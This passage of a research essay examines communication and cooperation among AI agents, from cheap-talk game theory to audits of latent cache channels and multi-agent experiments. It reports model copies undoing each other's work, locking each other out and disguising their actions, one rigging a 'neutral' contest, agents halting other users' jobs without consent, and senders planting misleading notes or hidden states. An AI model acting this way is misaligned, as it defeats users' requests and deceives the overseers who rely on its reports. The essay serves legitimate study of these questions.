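Let *b* be 0.1. If the second agent believed every number it received, the first would add 0.1 to the truth. The second would learn to subtract 0.1, and the first would then have a reason to add more. Exact numbers can't keep a stable meaning. In an equilibrium, where neither agent could do better by changing its strategy alone, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains *ω*. (In 2021, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.)

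Utgoff (2005), in *Credible Signaling in the “Letter of Recommendation” Game*, goes through the calculation. Suppose the intervals meet at the points *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on. A receiver that knows only the interval does best by choosing its midpoint. When *ω* lies exactly on a boundary *a<sub>i</sub>*, the sender must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, since otherwise it would use one of them beyond the boundary. Its ideal, *a<sub>i</sub>* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

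*a<sub>i</sub>* + *b* = ½[(*a*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *a<sub>i</sub>*)/2 + (*a<sub>i</sub>* + *a*<sub>*i*+1</sub>)/2]

Rearranging this gives

*a*<sub>*i*+1</sub> − *a<sub>i</sub>* = (*a<sub>i</sub>* − *a*<sub>*i*−1</sub>) + 4*b*

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one before. If the first has length *ℓ* and there are *N* of them, their lengths add up to *Nℓ* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which has to equal 1. Since *ℓ* must be greater than zero, an equilibrium with *N* distinct messages exists only if

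2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With *b* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so at most two messages can work. The boundary between the two messages is at 0.3. If the first agent says "low", the second will spend 0.15 of the time, and if it says "high", the second will spend 0.65. If the true need is 0.2, the first agent would like the second to spend 0.3. With only two messages, it can exaggerate only by saying "high", but 0.65 is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so it honestly says "low".

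| Difference in ideals, *b* | Most messages, *N* | Most information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 0.00000000002 | over 131,072 | over 17 |

When *b* is 0.25 or more, the agents can convey nothing, because the receiver acts the same way whatever it hears. When *b* is 0.1, even a million-bit channel carries at most one bit about the need, and slightly less on average because "high" is the more likely message. The last row shows how nearly identical the agents' interests must be before they can use all 17 bits of a single token from the 131,072-token vocabulary described earlier.

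This limit applies to a single message over a reliable channel. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that the agents can usually do better if the channel sometimes replaces the message with a random one, and discusses other work in which a mediator or several rounds of conversation help. It also describes an example by the economist Roger Myerson in which a sender and a receiver can't communicate by reliable messages but can by a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two possible situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation they are in. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this uncertainty makes the arrangement acceptable to the sender. A less reliable channel can therefore sometimes convey more information, though none of these methods removes the effect of conflict.

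Language models don't behave like the sender in the theory, at least when their conflicting interest comes only from a prompt. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the state, the value of *b* and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. Without a hint about the equilibrium, the models typically announced the true state plus *b*. On a scale where 1 means full revelation, their messages scored 0.96 at *b* = 0.01 and 0.82 at *b* = 0.12, while the best equilibria would score 0.53 and 0.18. These averages exclude one model that broke the required format too often. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

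A receiver could subtract *b* from these reports, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. But being vague would have left them worse off in this test, because the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to their messages rather than an opponent that might respond. The result is encouraging for teams of current models, whose messages may stay informative despite some conflict of interest. It doesn't show what a model would do if it benefited from being vague. Several of the models could evidently have been more strategic. Once Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, the strongest model stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages.

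### Handing over the state itself

Sobel and Crawford's limit exists because the sender is free to say anything. Another line of theory, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, assumes that senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Under that assumption, information can get through even when interests conflict. Suppose the first agent can prove what the intake code needs and wants the second to spend more time on it. If the first agent says nothing, the second will suspect that the need is small. A sender with a fairly large need would therefore rather prove it. Silence then suggests an even smaller need, so senders with smaller needs also prefer to prove theirs, until only a sender with no need at all would stay silent.

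Passing a cache could even prevent the first agent from withholding information. If the software copied the first agent's whole internal state into the second, the second might learn the exact need no matter how far apart their interests were. For *b* = 0.1, the average losses would be as follows.

| | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Two messages | 0.031 | 0.041 |
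| Full revelation | 0 | 0.010 |

Both agents do best when the first fully reveals the need. Before it learns the need, even the first agent would prefer a channel that stops it from exaggerating. This is a good reason to think that latent channels could let agents with somewhat different goals cooperate more closely than words allow.

The argument only works, though, if the software rather than the sender decides what to transfer, because a sender that could choose which part of its cache to pass could again withhold information. The sender must also be unable to prepare a misleading state. A cache records what an agent has written to itself as well as what it has read, so the first agent could write "the intake code needs at least 0.6 of the time" in its notes before the transfer, and the cache would include that sentence. More subtly, if training rewarded the sender according to what the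 receiver did, the sender could learn to produce misleading hidden states, just as it could learn to produce misleading words.

The receiver must also be able to find the need in the cache and tell the sender's evidence from its opinions. Since a copy can rebuild a cache from the complete transcript, a transcript that the sender couldn't edit would protect the receiver equally well. Sending either one requires a channel with enough capacity, but the receiver is protected because the sender can't choose what to include.

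Even a perfect transfer leaves the sender with a loss of *b*<sup>2</sup>, or 0.010 in the example. The first agent still wants 0.1 more time than the second will give it, and if it could, it might edit the schedule or undo the second agent's work. In Queller and Strassmann's terms, solving the communication problem has increased cooperation but has not removed the source of conflict.

Transferring a full cache could reduce *b* itself if the second agent began to follow the first agent's instructions. But the transfer would then unify the agents by changing one agent's goals. Developers can set agents' instructions directly, which no one can do for bees, so they could get the same result more easily by giving both agents the same instructions from the start.

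### Reproducing as a unit

Some biologists would require more than shared interests. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that a new evolutionary individual exists only when the composite reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole. Composites must differ from one another, some must leave more descendants than others, and the descendants must resemble their parents. Natural selection can then produce adaptations of the whole. This test is stricter than Queller and Strassmann's, which could count the bobtail squid and its bacteria as one organism even though the squid doesn't inherit them.

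Rainey, writing about partnerships between people and AI, concludes that present AI systems show "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update a model, so improvements accumulate, but the model doesn't produce separate offspring that compete. Most teams of agents don't even persist. Software assembles the three agents to repair the broken program, for example, and the team ceases to exist when they finish. Merging their caches would not change that, however completely it united them while they ran.

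A team could come closer to passing the test if developers copied it as a package, with its roles, instructions, tools and the contents of its shared store. A company might copy the package for a second project and alter a few roles. If packages that did well were copied more often, selection would act on teams. Relying on people to do the copying would not obviously disqualify a team, because Rainey allows for social and organisational arrangements that tie the parts' reproduction together.

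Whether developers copy single agents or whole teams would then affect the agents' interests. If developers copy the agent with the best individual record into new teams, an agent that takes credit for its colleagues' findings may spread, even if its teams do worse. If they copy only whole teams, an agent that harms its team also reduces its own chance of being copied. Over many rounds, copying whole teams could give the copies something like the common stake that cells have in a body. Agents could therefore become rivals under individual copying even if they share a cache, and partners under team copying even if they exchange only short notes.

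Rainey thinks businesses could become composites of this kind. Firms already compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system into a new setting, where it would recruit staff and produce a firm much like the first. Competition would favour the systems that spread most reliably, and Rainey expects such firms would tend to select and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. A composite whose parts share interests won't necessarily serve the people who started it. Rainey compares humanity's possible position to that of mitochondria, which remain essential to the cell but lost most of their genes and came under the control of its nucleus.

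## Does the receiver use what a latent channel carries?

Levin's argument depends on cells taking in what their neighbours pass on. It is uncertain whether AI agents do the same with what they receive through a latent channel. If one agent received another's whole cache but made no use of its content, the two would be no closer to being a single agent.

### Why a better score is not enough

If the agent that has read the search code repairs the family-records program more often after receiving the first agent's cache, it may have picked up the label "daughter" from the cache. But any long, well-formed cache might have helped, for example by making the agent work longer or keep to the expected answer format. A higher success rate fits both explanations.

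One way to separate them is to give the second agent the cache that the first would have produced from a different program, such as a library catalogue. That cache is just as well formed but contains nothing about families. If the repair succeeds equally often, the label made no difference.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, applied this mismatched-cache test to three published systems. They ran questions in batches of 20 and shifted the caches within each batch, so that every receiver got the cache for another question. Both conditions used exactly the same set of caches, and only the pairing of caches with questions changed. The effect of content is then

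*τ* = accuracy with the right cache − accuracy with the wrong cache

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) ran a similar but smaller audit. Between them, the two teams used the following substitutes for the right cache.

| Substitute | What the receiver gets | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched | The sender's cache for another question | Whether the content matters |
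| Irrelevant | A cache built from similar material without the needed fact | Whether the needed fact matters |
| Zeroed | A cache of the same shape, all zeros | What a real cache adds |
| Random | Random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real ones | Whether the cache affects the receiver at all |
| Self-generated | A cache the receiver made itself, with the same amount of computation | Whether a separate agent adds anything |
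| None | No cache | What the channel changes overall |

### When only the sender knows the answer

In one set of tests, Cheng and colleagues made sure the receiver needed information from the sender. They generated registries of four invented entries, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The sender read the registry, while the receiver saw only a question that named one signal word and asked which of four entities kept it, so a guess would be right 25 percent of the time. The agents ran on copies of one model and communicated through LatentMAS, which puts each agent's cache in front of the next agent's own.

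With Qwen3-8B and the right cache, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. It scored 23 to 25 percent when the sender had read an irrelevant registry. Three of the four other models also scored above 99 percent with the right cache. The fourth, Mistral-Nemo, scored 84 to 86 percent, although it answered almost every question correctly when it had the registry as text. Qwen3-8B still answered every question correctly when the researchers rewrote the registry as a short paragraph of prose.

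When given another question's cache, Qwen3-8B answered only about 11 percent of questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. In about 64 percent of cases it chose the option that would have been correct for the other question. The receiver had evidently used the wrong cache as if it were the right one, much as a cell in Levin's account takes a neighbour's signal for its own memory. But it relied on the cache only when it lacked a better source. When Cheng and colleagues also put the correct registry in its prompt as text, it answered all 500 questions correctly even with the wrong cache.

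These results prove that content got through, but not how much. The final cache covered 544 token positions, or about 80 megabytes for this model, while choosing among four options takes only two bits. Sending the registry as text also produced a perfect score, so the test is no evidence that the cache carried more than words could.

It is also unclear whether the receiver used the sender's latent thoughts or only the text the sender had read, since LatentMAS passes on both. When Cheng and colleagues used a setting that kept only the latest latent thoughts, accuracy fell to about 3.5 percent, whether the receiver got the right cache or the wrong one. Most of the receiver's answers were unreadable, so the setting may simply have disrupted the receiver. Still, the perfect scores are firm evidence only for the transfer of text that the sender had read.

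### When the receiver could answer alone

Most papers on latent channels report results on standard benchmarks, where the receiver sees the whole question. Cheng and colleagues repeated the mismatched-cache test on school mathematics, school science and medical examination questions, with 500 questions and five runs in each condition. They tested whether the effect of content was reliably smaller than 2.8 percentage points, a threshold based on the average gain of 2.8 percent that Zou and colleagues had reported over teams that use text.

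In all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, the right and wrong caches were equivalent within that margin. With Mistral-Nemo, the right cache did slightly worse than the wrong one, but the results varied too much to establish equivalence. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for the five combinations that Cheng and colleagues also ran without a cache.

| Benchmark and model | No cache | Zeroed | Wrong cache | Right cache |
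|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 92.4 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| School science, Qwen3-4B | 95.6 | 95.8 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
| School mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| School science, Qwen3-8B | 96.6 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| Medicine, Qwen3-8B | 64.2 | 60.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 |

The content had a small but detectable benefit in one case, school mathematics with Qwen3-4B, where accuracy was 1.5 points higher with the right cache than with the wrong one. But the same model did even better with no cache. On science, a real cache, right or wrong, lowered its accuracy by more than seven points. Random caches reduced accuracy to below 2 percent on every benchmark, so the receivers weren't ignoring their caches.

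The medical questions show how misleading a simpler comparison can be. Zeroing the cache cost the receiver 14.7 points, which looks like strong evidence of communication, but mismatching it cost only 0.4. Cheng and colleagues divide the total as follows:

14.68 = 3.68 + 10.60 + 0.40

The receiver scored 3.68 points lower with a cache of zeros than with no cache. Replacing the zeros with any real cache from the medical test raised the score by 10.60 points, and using the cache with the right content raised it by another 0.40.

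Better formatting could account for most or all of the 10.60 points. Cheng and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their software could not read it, which happened with 554 of 2,500 answers without a cache and 34 with the right cache. Among the readable answers, the receiver was right about 82 percent of the time without a cache and 76 percent with the right one. That comparison probably overstates the receiver's accuracy without a cache, because the unreadable answers may have come mainly from hard questions. But it provides no evidence that the cache improved the receiver's medical reasoning.

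*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* (2026) reports a cruder test with a similar result. Removing the transfer between agents left accuracy about the same or higher on mathematics and science. On writing code, LatentMAS did better than a single agent, but a team that exchanged text did substantially better than LatentMAS, though more slowly.

### Three channels under the same test

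Cheng and colleagues also ran the registry test on Cache-to-Cache, the trained translator, and on KVComm, which sends only selected layers of a cache (here 11 of 36). The table shows the percentage of correct answers over three runs, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver throughout.

| What the receiver got | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right cache | 100.0 | 31.6 | 23.0 |
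| Another question's cache | 11.1 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| A cache of an irrelevant registry | 24.3 | 23.8 | 21.3 |
| A zeroed cache | 1.8 | 24.3 | 6.0 |
| The registry as text | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

KVComm carried some content, since the right cache beat the wrong one by 7 to 11 points in every run, but its effect was only about a tenth of LatentMAS's. With Cache-to-Cache, the researchers detected no transfer of the registry's content. A translated cache did much better than zeros, but which registry it came from made no detectable difference.

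This fits Cache-to-Cache's earlier difficulty with passing on new information. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) point out in *Latent Cache Flow* that Cache-to-Cache translates individual tokens, so both models need to be given the same text. Cheng and colleagues tested one released version of each system, and they don't claim that Cache-to-Cache's published gains are spurious.

*Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Cache-to-Cache on questions that both models could see. A receiver with 0.6 billion parameters answered 285 of 742 science questions correctly on its own, 346 with a text message from a helper model and 366 with the helper's cache. A receiver with 8 billion parameters answered 617 correctly on its own, 645 with text and 598 with the cache.

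Even the gains need a control, because anything that changes a receiver's answers will turn some wrong ones into right ones by chance. Li, Yang and colleagues measured this effect with two controls, a message written for another question and the same answer options in a different order. After adjusting for how often each input changed an answer, they found that the cache produced more corrections than the controls only when the receiver was the smallest model. With the larger receivers, text messages generally did better than the controls, but the cache did not.

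The researchers also considered a hypothetical selector that picks a correct answer whenever the receiver produces one, whether alone, with text or with a cache. This selector would do much better than the receiver alone, but it kept a median of 76 percent of that gain when the researchers replaced the real messages with the controls. Most of the gain could therefore come from the receiver's answers being unstable rather than from the messages supplying knowledge it lacks.

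### Dividing a gain into two parts

Zhang and Emu compared LatentMAS with a receiver that got no message, and divided the change in accuracy into two parts:

overall change = effect of a message made for another question + effect of the right content

| Test | Model | Overall change | Another question's message | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
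| School mathematics | Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| School science | Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| School science | Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On competition mathematics, the 4B model gained 15 points, but it would have gained 8.33 even with messages about other problems. On school mathematics, the overall change of one point is the sum of two larger effects that nearly cancel out. For the 4B model, receiving a message was harmful in itself, but the right content made up most of the loss. For the 8B model, receiving a message helped and the right content hurt.

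These numbers come from small samples. The competition test had 60 problems for the 4B model, so the 15-point gain is nine problems. The content accounts for four of them, and the 95 percent interval for its effect is 0.4 to 12.5 points. The reversal on school mathematics depends on 60 questions for the 8B model. Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions and found a content effect of exactly zero for that model, with an interval of about one point either way, so the −2.29 may well be chance. For the 4B model, both teams found a positive effect. Zhang and Emu could not show that any of their content effects was negligible, which they defined as less than one point.

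They also tested whether a separate agent was necessary. On school mathematics, the 4B receiver did about as well with a message it had generated itself as with the sender's. On competition mathematics, the 8B receiver did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own. Its own message about the problem didn't help compared with having no message, whereas the sender's messages about other problems added 8.13 points. If this isn't chance, something other than the solution must have helped, perhaps the sender's role instructions, which all its messages share.

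Cheng and colleagues did not test competition mathematics, which is harder for these models than the school questions. A content effect there would fit the pattern that receivers use a message more when they need it.

### What the vectors contain

Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, set out to show that latent messages have a large advantage over words, but concluded that they do not. Such an advantage would be expected if words lose most of what a hidden state contains.

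Wenzel used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Turning a state into text and reading it back replaced 88 percent of the features with different ones. A simple classifier could identify the concept under discussion 99.4 percent of the time from the sparse features and 80.4 percent from the text channel. But when agents had to use the messages in tasks about concepts expressed in different languages, the latent channel performed only as well as text. Adding latent features to a text message didn't help either.

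Wenzel's explanation is that the lost features mostly or entirely encode how something was worded. "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth's mother is Alice" would produce different features, but a receiver can use either to identify Beth's mother. This is plausible, though the classifier's 19-point advantage suggests that the text also lost some clues to the concept itself, which the tasks may not have required. The tasks also favoured text in one respect, because a task that spans languages depends on meaning and makes the original wording almost useless.

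Other work depends on the exact wording. A note that the intake code "links each parent to their children" would preserve the meaning but lose the label "daughter", which the repair depends on. Wenzel's tasks did not test this, and Wenzel acknowledges that finding a practical advantage for latent channels would require deeper tasks.

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* (2026) examines the hidden states of a four-agent latent team working on mathematics, science and code. An agent's task and role could be identified almost perfectly from its states. Beyond that, the agents' information was highly redundant, and most of the available space was effectively unused. The states also indicated whether an answer was correct, most clearly in the middle layers, but a single model's states did so equally well. Much of the states' apparent richness therefore seems to have been in the underlying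 model before the agents communicated.

### How much of a cache the receiver needs

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the cache a receiver needs when it can and cannot read the question. They divided the cache of Qwen3-4B into 288 groups of keys and values, passed it to a copy and set all but the most important groups to zero. A copy that could also read the question solved 88.3 percent of the school mathematics problems with 10 groups, compared with 91.7 percent with all 288. A copy that could not read the question still did badly with 150 groups and recovered only when it had more.

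The second condition doesn't need a mismatched cache, because a receiver that has never seen the problem can hardly solve it unless the cache conveys what it is. In the first condition, sending more could do harm. The copy solved 87.6 percent of the problems with 50 well-chosen groups, but only 60.5 percent with 50 random groups.

Li, An and Du (2026), in *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, shortened the messages in LatentMAS. Their software ranks the tokens in each agent's prompt by how strongly the agent's latent thoughts attended to them, and keeps the top 10 to 20 percent. It then adds a small correction to the remaining values, which summarises the information found only in the discarded ones.

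Accuracy stayed close to that of the full cache on most of nine benchmarks. With one version of the method, it fell from 89.0 to 87.5 percent on school mathematics and rose from 58.2 to 59.7 percent on one coding test. The largest loss was on graduate-level science questions, from 39.3 to 34.0 percent. Li, An and Du conclude that accuracy depends on how useful the preserved state is to the next agent, and suggest that the discarded part may have been a distraction on coding tasks.

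The audits suggest that in some of these tests, discarding most of the cache did little harm because the receiver hardly needed its content. The receiver had the question as text in every test, and Cheng and colleagues found that on school mathematics and science the same model did almost as well with the wrong cache as with the right one. The loss on graduate-level science is more informative because it suggests that the discarded part contained something the receiver could use.

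### When capacity becomes used information

Let *S* be what the sender has, *X* what the receiver already has, and *A* the receiver's answer. If the channel is the only connection between them, the information about *S* that the answer can reflect, beyond what was already in *X*, has two upper limits:

*I*(*S*; *A* | *X*) ≤ min{*H*(*S* | *X*), capacity}

*H*(*S* | *X*) is the information that the sender has and the receiver lacks. When two copies of a model in LatentMAS read the same benchmark question, a receiver that knows the sender's instructions could reproduce the sender's thoughts. *H*(*S* | *X*) is therefore zero, and a larger cache cannot raise it. The cache might still contain a step that the receiver could have worked out but didn't, which may be what happened on competition mathematics.

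In the registry test, *H*(*S* | *X*) is greater than zero, meaning *X* does not fully determine *S*, and LatentMAS transmits the missing information. Cache-to-Cache also had ample capacity and a receiver that needed the content, but the content had no detectable effect. The receiver must also be able to read the form in which the content arrives.

A channel with far less capacity can succeed if the receiver has learned to read it. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) used models that start from a masked answer and revise it over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. Each message was four vectors of 128 numbers, or one kilobyte in total. In one task, the receiver knew which of ten codes it needed, and the other agent had the list of codes. The receiver answered correctly 100 percent of the time with the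 right messages, 9.8 percent of the time with no messages, and never with messages from another example. When the researchers changed an entry in the other agent's list, the receiver's answer changed to match every time.

They also split the evidence for science questions between two agents, so that each had one of the two facts needed. The receiver scored 72.6 percent without messages, 80.8 percent with four exchanges and 46.8 percent with messages from the wrong question. The timing of messages also mattered. A single exchange just before the decision scored highest, at 87.8 percent, perhaps because earlier messages passed on half-formed conclusions. In the code task, a single late exchange gave only 10.8 percent, because the other agent has to learn which code to look up before it can reply.

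Gazzaev and colleagues trained a separate channel for each task and did not compare it with text. For the science questions, they trained the messages to preserve the correct option. The messages may therefore have carried the sender's choice among the eight options, which takes only three bits, instead of the fact that supports it.

A channel's capacity is therefore a poor measure of how closely it couples two agents. One kilobyte changed a receiver's answers in a predictable way, while a translated cache thousands of times larger left it with no more information about the registry.

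For the three agents with the broken program, *H*(*S* | *X*) is large, but most of it is irrelevant to the repair, so only part of it should be sent. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*, Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) used the receiver's question to choose what to send. Three agents each read at least 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles, and the software passed on the parts of their cached internal state that received the most concentrated attention from the question. With Qwen3-8B, the full caches would have left the receiver no room to answer. Given a quarter of the cache positions, it fully answered 55.3 percent of 50 questions, compared with 40.7 percent when the agents wrote reports. Across four families of models, the advantage over written reports was 7.3 to 20.7 percentage points.

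When Rossi and colleagues kept one-sixteenth of the positions, accuracy fell from 46 to 23 percent if the software selected them using an unrelated question. The messages were the same size, so the receiver's use of the channel depended on which positions the software selected. Sending the selected content as text may provide much of the same advantage. The software can send each selected source token as an ordinary token number, which makes the message about 75 times smaller. Most of the message is then a long quotation from the source. The agent that needs to know how the intake code labels a daughter could ask for that line and receive it as text.

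## Does closer coupling raise cooperation and lower conflict?

If the agent with the search code receives the line about "daughter" word for word, it could use the line to finish the repair. If it has been told to value only its own fix, it could also use the line to overwrite the other agent's work more efficiently. Levin's account predicts that agents will cooperate more and fight less as they share more of their state. On the evolutionary account, cooperation and conflict depend mainly on what the agents stand to gain. To separate these predictions, an experiment has to change either the coupling or the goals while holding the other fixed, and count helpful and harmful acts separately. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 do part of this.

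### Three copies and one program

In an Anthropic study from August 2026, copies of the same model sabotaged one another. The researchers had three copies, each on its own machine, translate a Python program on a fourth machine. They gave each copy a different target language and told none of them about the other copies. They watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

The copies were tightly coupled because any change one made to the program altered what the others found there. With every model, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid one another's work, shut one another out and sometimes disguised what they were doing.

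The runs ended in one of four ways: one copy won by force, usually by removing the others' access; all but one gave up; all of them agreed to a truce; or the fight was still going on when time ran out. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

Every model had the same conflicting instructions and the same shared machine, so the coupling can't explain this difference. The copies did use communication to arrange truces, leaving notes in files and edit descriptions, but the older models could have left the same notes. Anthropic suspects the difference depends on whether a model keeps considering what the others are trying to do. General ability wasn't enough, because copies of the highly capable Mythos Preview often locked the others out before making peace. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 learned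 its restraint from training aimed at cooperation.

A lockout stops the fighting as effectively as a truce, so counting only hostile acts near the end of a run would not distinguish the two. Even a truce doesn't give the copies the same goal. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. The copy working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. After the contest, the losers handed over the program and abandoned what their users had asked for.

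### Avoiding conflict by working apart

Agents can also reduce conflict by interacting less. In another experiment, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository, where they proposed changes in "pull requests" that someone had to merge into the main program.

The researchers measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents merged and how much they worked on the same files. For each file, they took the proportion that other agents had written, and they gave more weight to the files an agent had contributed to most. An agent that wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 in another would score

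0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both groups closed few of them. Their changes often clashed, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but only because the typical agent kept almost entirely to its own files. These groups had moved closer to the strawberry plants in Queller and Strassmann's table, with less conflict and less cooperation. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while sharing files to a fair degree.

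All the groups had the same forum, so having a place to talk did not determine which of these patterns appeared. The instructions made little difference either. The researchers got similar results when they assigned teams and when they named one agent chief executive, and the games were poor in every case.

Agents lose little by working separately when the task divides easily. With Mythos Preview, a group of 45 agents looking for security flaws found 266 using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's finds were in code that the independent agents had no instructions to search. In the core code, the group and the independent agents found about the same number of flaws per token.

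Results are mixed for agents with a common goal and an open channel. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. But *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team with a shared directory matched the success rate of four times as many agents working independently. In another task, four communicating agents compressed an image classifier to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four that worked alone.

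The studies make different comparisons, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Park and colleagues compared agents that shared their progress with many separate attempts. Each agent attempted the whole problem, so agents that shared could use each other's breakthroughs. *CooperBench* compared cooperating agents with one agent that had all the work in a single context. Park and colleagues also found that independent agents could do better when computing power was short or progress was hard to measure. The Fermat runs were a favourable case for a shared store because they had plenty of computing power and clear feedback from Lean.

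### When each agent has its own user

Agents that work for different people have partly conflicting goals, even if nobody wants conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated 77 such situations in four settings. Researchers shared an overnight computing budget, programmers shared a queue for testing and merging code, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups of friends or colleagues shared a meal order or a booking. In each setting, one agent serving everyone did better than a team with one agent per user.

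The clearest evidence that a message channel can help comes from the computing budget task, in which the budget was too small for all the jobs and the agents had to decide which mattered most. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 7 percent of the best possible value without messages and 30 percent with them, while a single agent achieved 64 percent. Teams of Sonnet 5 agents achieved 2 percent without messages and 12 percent with them, while a single agent achieved 32 percent.

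The single agent resembles the result of a complete merger, because it has every request in one context. It also has the job of serving every user, so merging the agents combines both their information and their interests. We can't tell from this comparison which matters more, so the single agent's success doesn't necessarily support the view that richer coupling unites agents.

Paliskara and colleagues left the message channel in place but added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank the jobs by value. With four or eight users, the Claude teams then did better than the single agent. The next table shows the code queue results as a percentage of the best possible plan and the clinic results as the percentage of urgent patients handled successfully.

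| Setting and model | Team that exchanged messages | Same channel, better instructions | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code queue, Opus 5 | 81 | 97 | 92 |
| Code queue, Sonnet 5 | 78 | 97 | 93 |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 70.5 | 95.3 | 84.3 |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 65.3 | 91.8 | 74.2 |

The comparison with the single agent isn't entirely fair, because the improved teams had help that it lacked. In the code queue, they had a lead and knew the release manager's order of priority, which the single agent had to work out for itself. In the clinic, the agents had new rules, such as booking an urgent patient before ending the call. A single agent with the same help might have done better still. But the comparison with the original teams is sound, and it shows that a large part of their shortfall had nothing to do with how much they could communicate.

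In the clinic, adding direct messages sometimes lowered success. Every team could read shared patient notes and the calendar, and some could also message each other directly. With Opus 5, success was 81.0 percent with the shared records alone and 69.5 percent with messages as well. For four of the five models, teams without messages did at least as well as teams with them. The exception was GPT-5.6-terra, whose agents often stopped responding when they had no message channel.

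Missing facts were not the main problem for Opus 5. Paliskara and colleagues looked at cases where a patient's symptoms came in over several calls and the messaging team failed to book the patient in time. In 80 percent of these cases, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. In 57 percent, the agent handling the patient had them when it last acted. Many of these agents offered an appointment on a later day because booking an urgent patient meant moving someone else's routine visit.

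The group orders show the opposite problem, in which a message is sent but arrives too late. In one scenario, four colleagues shared a $92.00 dinner budget. Darius, who has coeliac disease, had left a note asking the group not to buy him a special gluten-free meal, since two ordinary gluten-free sides would do. An order that followed the note came to $91.90.

Across all these scenarios, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in 94 to 99 percent of completed runs. But in only 47 to 67 percent did it have the request in its context when it placed the order. The order met the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when the request was in context, compared with 19 to 36 percent when it wasn't.

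Paliskara and colleagues then repeated runs that had failed, but this time the software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, 73.1 percent of the failed runs succeeded with Opus 5 and 62.3 percent with Sonnet 5. When the runs were repeated without the rule, 45.5 and 30.3 percent succeeded, because the agents don't act the same way each time. The rule therefore added about 28 and 32 percentage points. It increased the information the agents used without increasing the channel's capacity, so the result is good evidence that this form of coupling can improve cooperation.

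Open conflict varied widely between models that had the same channel. When agents shared the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank another user's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because some of the affected jobs were less valuable. A group can therefore score well despite conflict, and agents that avoid conflict may still not be cooperating.

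### Changing the reward and keeping the channel

These teams differed in their models or their instructions. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) instead changed what training rewarded and kept the message channel the same. They trained teams of four copies of a small Qwen model to decide when to work, send messages and read them.

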